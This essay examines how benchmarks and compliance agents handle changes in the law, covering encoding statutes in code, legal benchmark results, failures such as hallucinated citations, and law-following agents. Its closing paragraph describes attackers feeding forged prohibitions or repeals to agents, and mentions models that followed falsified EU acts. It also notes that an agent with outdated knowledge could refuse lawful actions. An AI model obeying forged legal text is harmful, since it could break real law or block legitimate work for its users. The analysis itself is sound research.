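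The main objection is that whoever writes the code has to interpret the law, and readers can't see this in the finished program. Lorenzo and colleagues concede that a programmer using Catala has to commit to one reading. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act and produced different programs unless they agreed on key terms first. In another study, programs based on competing readings of Italy's electoral law produced different members of parliament from the same votes. When a language model writes the program, there may be nobody who remembers choosing one reading over another.

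One reply is that an official who decides a case by hand also picks a reading, and often doesn't write it down. In code, the choice between the strict and the generous Korean reading is a single date that anyone can find and challenge. This is a good reply, but only if people check the code. An official's odd reading affects only that official's cases, whereas a program used by a tax authority applies its reading to everybody at once, possibly years before a court rules on it.

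Bae responds by testing the reading against independent records. This is better than grading programs against their authors' opinions, but agreement with the records doesn't show whether a reading is correct or just a common mistake. Few areas of law also have records as good as the Korean ones.

A third reply is to encode less. For the German hospital rule, a program can compare the forecast with the threshold and send doubtful cases to a person. Disputed dates can be handled in a similar way. For the affected companies between April 2018 and March 2021, the Korean function could return "disputed" and give both possible answers with the paragraph that causes the doubt. Because of the objection, we cannot rely on a program to settle what the law means, but most of the reasons for putting dates into code still hold.

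## From legal benchmarks to autonomous compliance work

Keeping a company compliant involves noticing that the law has changed, turning the rule into code, and acting on the result. The best-known legal benchmarks cover single steps of this work, and nearly all treat the law as fixed.

### Tests that assume the law stands still

LegalBench, probably the most widely used legal benchmark, has 162 tasks, most of them on US law. They include spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling a rule and predicting an outcome. In one published example, the model has to find where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, and neither the question nor the answer has a date. If the US courts ever renumbered the rules, a model that had learned the new numbers would be marked wrong. In one task that does concern legal status, the model has to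 decide whether a sentence from a judgment overrules an earlier case. But the prompt contains the sentence, so the model doesn't need to know which cases still stand.

LawBench (2023) and LexEval (2024) do much the same for Chinese law. One LawBench task gives the model only the law's name and the article's number and has it recite the article, so reciting an older version counts as wrong even if that version still governs old cases. The original studies tested 51 and 38 models respectively, all now old.

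GerLayQA, a set of questions from German laypeople with lawyers' answers, excludes questions on amended statutes. This keeps the answer key correct but removes the questions that could show whether a system used the wrong version of a law.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXam*, used 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. They concede that some of the exams' model answers may be out of date because the law has changed. For example, until the end of 2022, Swiss law reserved three quarters of a child's statutory share of an inheritance for the child, whatever the will provided, and since January 2023 it has reserved half. An AI model that answers a 2018 exam with today's figure loses marks even though the figure is correct under current law. The dataset records each exam's year, so researchers could look for this effect by comparing scores on old and recent exams.

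The testing company Vals AI avoided the problem in a different way. Its CaseLaw v2 test gave models the right documents in the prompt, which were Canadian court decisions newer than their training data, and asked questions about them. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) has the final results. The company has stopped running the test on new models because scores had levelled off, although the best was only 79%. GPT-4.1 had beaten the much newer GPT-5.5, which suggests that the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones.

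These are the best published scores, with the LegalBench figure from Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026):

| Test | Best score | Model | Treatment of legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, October 2026 | 88.6% | Claude Fable 5 | Questions mostly undated |
| LEXam, essay questions | 70.2 out of 100 | GPT-5 | Model answers from 2016 to 2023 |
| LEXam, 16 options | 52.5% | GPT-5.2 | Same |
| CaseLaw v2, May 2026 | 79.3% | Grok 4.3 | Researchers supply the decisions |

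GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 86.0% on LegalBench, so more than a year of new models has raised the score by less than three points. A high score shows that a model handles common legal tasks well, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model can tell a repealed rule from a current one.

### A survey of fifty states

US unemployment insurance is a harder test. Each state has its own rules within a federal scheme, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling a 200-page set of tables that compares them. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark, LaborBench, and gave models state codes from the same year. This also fixes the law at one point in time, but the questions and sources date from about the same time. Five older models with ordinary retrieval, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3,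 answered roughly 70% of the yes/no questions correctly at best.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) then tested three finished tools on 1,647 of these questions. Two were commercial products, Westlaw AI from Thomson Reuters and Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, which the companies advertise for surveys of all fifty states. The third, STARA, is a research system from Stanford that preserves the structure of each code, attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision, and has a language model judge which provisions are relevant.

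| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% |
| STARA | 83% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% |

(Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.)

Many of STARA's mistakes came from expired rules that the code still contains. A Michigan section sets the weekly benefit at 67% of a worker's average after-tax wage, but only for benefit years that began before October 2000. An Indiana formula covers only claims from before July 2012. STARA gave the Michigan formula as the state's method. It described the Indiana one as historical but still answered yes. A date filter wouldn't catch this error, because the section is in force and the end date is part of its wording. Afane and colleagues add that the questions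 didn't specify whether expired rules count, so some of these answers are wrong only if they don't.

The corrections to the answer key are a rare measurement of human error. STARA reported 181 provisions that were missing from the government's tables. The researchers checked each one and found that the lawyers had missed 135 real provisions, so the lawyers got at least 8% of the 1,647 answers wrong. For Michigan, they missed nine of 31. The true rate may be higher, since nobody rechecked the answers on which STARA and the lawyers agreed. These errors are all omissions, though, and the study doesn't measure how often the lawyers relied on a rule that no longer applied.

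The 92% isn't quite comparable with the commercial scores. The research team, which includes people who built STARA, fully corrected the answer key only for STARA's responses. In a smaller check, three of Lexis+ AI's eight apparent false alarms and five of Westlaw AI's 47 also turned out to be right, but corrections at that rate would not close the gap.

AI has also outperformed lawyers on ordinary research questions. In July 2025, Vals AI asked ChatGPT and three legal products 200 such questions and compared their answers with those of lawyers. All four systems outscored the lawyers, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the systems finished within four points of each other. The test allowed no follow-up questions, and Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't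 Play'* notes in its title that the largest vendors did not take part. Neither account gives separate results for questions about laws that had changed.

### Agents that finish whole tasks

Several tests from 2026 grade finished work. On the legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had led with 42.9% of answers fully correct, but by 5 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard with 55.8%, just ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

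The leaderboard breaks down scores by question type for only 14 models, none of them among the 24 highest-ranked, so we don't know whether the current leaders are better at checking if a rule is still good law or only at legal research in general. The 14 models averaged 27.3% on questions about whether a rule is still good law, against 28.4% on all questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the good-law questions, with 55%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 of these questions, which would make each one worth more than three points.

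Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, published a test of longer tasks in May. The agent gets an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). On 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with 27.1% of tasks passed in full, although it met 96.3% of the individual requirements. If requirements failed independently, about 35 per task would produce that gap, since 0.963³⁵ is about 0.27.

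*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the leading score on Harvey's tasks rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. It also reports that no model has fully completed any matter on LegalReasonBench, a set of expert-written cases from the company micro1.

Vals AI breaks the Harvey results down by practice area but doesn't score the date or status of the law used. It runs the tasks without internet access, so an agent works from the client's files and its own memory and can't look up an amendment. Artificial Analysis' separate version, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Graders check for hallucinations by comparing the work with the task's documents, so an agent that faithfully applied an outdated statute from the file would probably pass that check.

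Two other tests concern compliance directly. *ReguSim* (2026) places trading agents in a simulated market where software checks every order against fixed rules. It tests whether agents obey a rule separately from whether they know it, since an agent can correctly describe a ban on reselling certain shares and then sell them. Some agents had few orders rejected partly because they hardly traded. In a companion test on spotting violations in transaction records, the best language model did worse than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples.

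*CXBench* (2026) covers customer service in regulated industries and scores the outcome separately from the process. For example, an agent might open the right account for a customer without first giving a legally required warning. Each obligation has a "rule card", which links a legal provision to the behaviour that would satisfy it and to the evidence in the log.

In both tests, the researchers chose the rules in advance, so the agent never has to find out whether a rule is in force. CXBench's designers could easily add a start date and an end date to each card, then run the same customer conversation on dates before and after a change. This doesn't appear to be a priority in the 2026 literature on agents. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes existing benchmarks as covering procedural accuracy, legal reasoning, judgment quality, ethics and fairness, and legal status isn't on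 the list.

### One compliance task, step by step

Suppose a company launched an image generator in the EU in July 2026 and uses an agent to comply with the AI Act. Because the system was on the market before August, the company has until 2 December to start marking its output as AI-generated. The agent has to complete five steps to meet that deadline, and then keep doing a sixth for as long as the product is on sale.

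| Step | In this case | Closest evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the change | Notice that the Omnibus affects marking | LaborBench's counts of missed provisions | How many changes an agent misses in a year, and for how long |
| Establish its status | A proposal at first, in force since 27 July | Tests on overruled cases and replaced technical standards | Any test that includes bills |
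| Find the date for this company | 2 December, because it launched before 2 August | Bae's study of one Korean transitional clause | The same for many clauses |
| Apply the rule | Decide which images need marking | Law exams, tax returns, Harvey's tasks | Scores that depend on the version used |
| Act | Release the marking feature and keep a record | ReguSim and CXBench | Rules that change during the test |
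| Check again | Watch for further amendments | None | Any test that runs for months |

Hariri and Ho note that software companies already sell products that scan for regulatory changes, which covers part of the first step. A buyer would want to know what share of relevant changes a product catches, and measuring that requires a complete list of those changes. Official amendment records are the obvious source, but they have gaps and delays.

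Secondary sources can mislead the agent at the second step. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), a paper on financial uses of language models, describes the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of a provisional agreement reached in May. The delay took effect on 27 July. An agent that relied only on this careful paper in December would wrongly report the delay as provisional.

The third step depends on the launch date, which is in the company's own records and not in any legal database. A press release, a contract and a sales log may each give a different date. None of the dated legal tests requires an agent to find such a fact in a company's files and use it to choose between two start dates. Harvey's tasks come closest in form because they include a client's documents, so a version with conflicting launch dates would be useful.

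Rechecking is hard because the same tool can give different answers to the same question. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all fifty states and once for three states at a time, and 12 answers changed. An agent that asks such a tool every month whether anything is new can't tell whether a different answer reflects a change in the law or the tool's inconsistency. It would be safer to store the provision's text and dates, compare them with the official source using ordinary code, and call a model only when something differs.

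### How errors add up

The numbers in this part are illustrative, since nobody has measured an agent on all of these steps. If the steps are independent and step *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

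A company also has many obligations. If it has 200 and the agent uses the wrong version for 2% of them, it gets four wrong on average. The chance that it gets at least one wrong is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

For a 95% chance of no version error at all, the rate would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

Real errors aren't independent. An agent that is unsure about a provision may fail at several steps of the same task, so the failures overlap and more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. But if 40 of the 200 obligations come from one regulation and the agent has the wrong start date for it, all 40 are wrong at once. That could stop a product launch, whereas four scattered mistakes a year may be tolerable.

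By the same arithmetic, a human compliance team that missed provisions at the 8% rate found in the Labor Department's survey would miss 16 of 200. That rate comes from a different task, so it shows only that people make mistakes too.

### Failures on record

The best-documented failures in practice involve citations that don't exist. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that his list of British cases reached 100 entries in October, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025. About 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Worldwide, Afane and colleagues count more than four hundred court cases with citations or statutes that AI tools, mostly consumer chatbots, invented.

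There seems to be no comparable list of errors involving real law that no longer applied, but this doesn't show that such errors are rarer. An opponent who looks up an invented case finds nothing and tells the judge, but one who looks up a repealed section finds it, with the right number and wording, and may miss the error. Compliance work usually has no opponent, so an error may go unnoticed until an inspection.

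In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, counting wrong answers as well as invented sources. In one example, Lexis+ AI stated that US courts review abortion restrictions under the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for businesses had told users that no local rule required shops to accept cash. That was true until the city introduced such a rule in 2020, but nobody outside the project knows whether old text caused the mistake.

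### Who has to check, and when an agent should stop

Courts and professional bodies hold users responsible for checking AI output. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who do research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them professionally. The American Bar Association's ethics committee took a similar view in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), under which the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

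These duties work better against invented citations than outdated ones. The High Court includes the government's legislation database among its examples of authoritative sources. A lawyer who looks up an invented section there will find nothing. But the database can lag behind recent amendments, so a lawyer who checks a section as instructed could still confirm the old wording.

Companies that aren't law firms don't have these professional duties, but they are still responsible if they break the law. In EU finance, further obligations depend on what the AI is used for. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, an office assistant, a tool for searching internal policies and a system that helps assess creditworthiness may bring different duties, even if all three run on the same model.

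A company could reduce the checking by having the agent refer doubtful cases to a person. Drozdov and colleagues did not measure whether agents do this at the right moments, leaving that to future work. A test would have to count referrals as well as errors, because an agent that refers every case makes no errors. The ReguSim traders similarly avoided violations by hardly trading.

Suppose an agent handles 200 obligations, gets four wrong and refers 30 to a person. If it picks the 30 at random, an average of 3.4 errors remain. If the 30 include three of the four errors, only one remains. The benefit of referral therefore depends on whether the agent is unsure about the obligations it gets wrong.

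Models may not catch errors about legal dates. In the German tests, ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer a question about law that had changed after its training, and judges given a faulty amendment record usually accepted the outdated citation. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares methods for estimating a model's confidence, partly on LEXam's questions. But exam questions don't isolate changes in the law, and a model with no information about an amendment has no basis for lowering its confidence in the old rule.

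So a company shouldn't rely only on the model's confidence to trigger a referral. Ordinary code can refer a case to a person whenever the provision changed within the past year, the amending act has a transitional clause, the application date is still in the future, or the official record hasn't been updated recently. These rules would also refer many cases that the agent had right. But they don't depend on the agent detecting what it has missed, and the company can count in advance how many obligations they would cover.

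### Agents built to obey the law

Compliance agents help a company follow the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should also design agents to obey the law themselves. Such an agent would be loyal to its user but would refuse to act illegally on the user's behalf. They want governments to require this where the stakes are high, especially inside government, and for a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

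Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that models can now read laws in ordinary language, so developers can align agents with a large body of existing law. Research on dated law also finds that models are good at reading a provision when given the right text. But as in the French tax study, they still answer wrongly if given the wrong version.

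The proposal is less exposed to this problem than it might seem. Murder, fraud and bribery were crimes before any current model's training began and will be crimes next year. An agent deciding what to do next is also usually subject to the law in force today, so a bias towards newer law does little harm. The risk is that its knowledge of the law is out of date. An AI agent acting for a landlord in Germany that still applied the old rule that a tenant's objection had to be on signed paper would have rejected valid emails in 2025 while trying to follow the law. An agent could also refuse to do something that parliament had legalised the month before.

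The difficulty increases as the set of laws grows. Tax, employment and product rules change often and contain the transitional clauses that models tend to miss. Some present actions also depend on past law. An agent correcting a company's 2018 tax return today has to use the 2018 rate. For such rules, a law-following agent would have to be designed with a dated source of law and a way to determine which date matters.

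Attackers could use forged laws to manipulate an agent that obeys whatever law it reads, just as some models followed Molfetta and colleagues' falsified EU acts. A forged prohibition could stop the agent from doing something legal, and a forged repeal could lead it to break a law that is still in force. Its developers would therefore have to control where it gets the law, ideally by having it fetch every provision from the official publisher.
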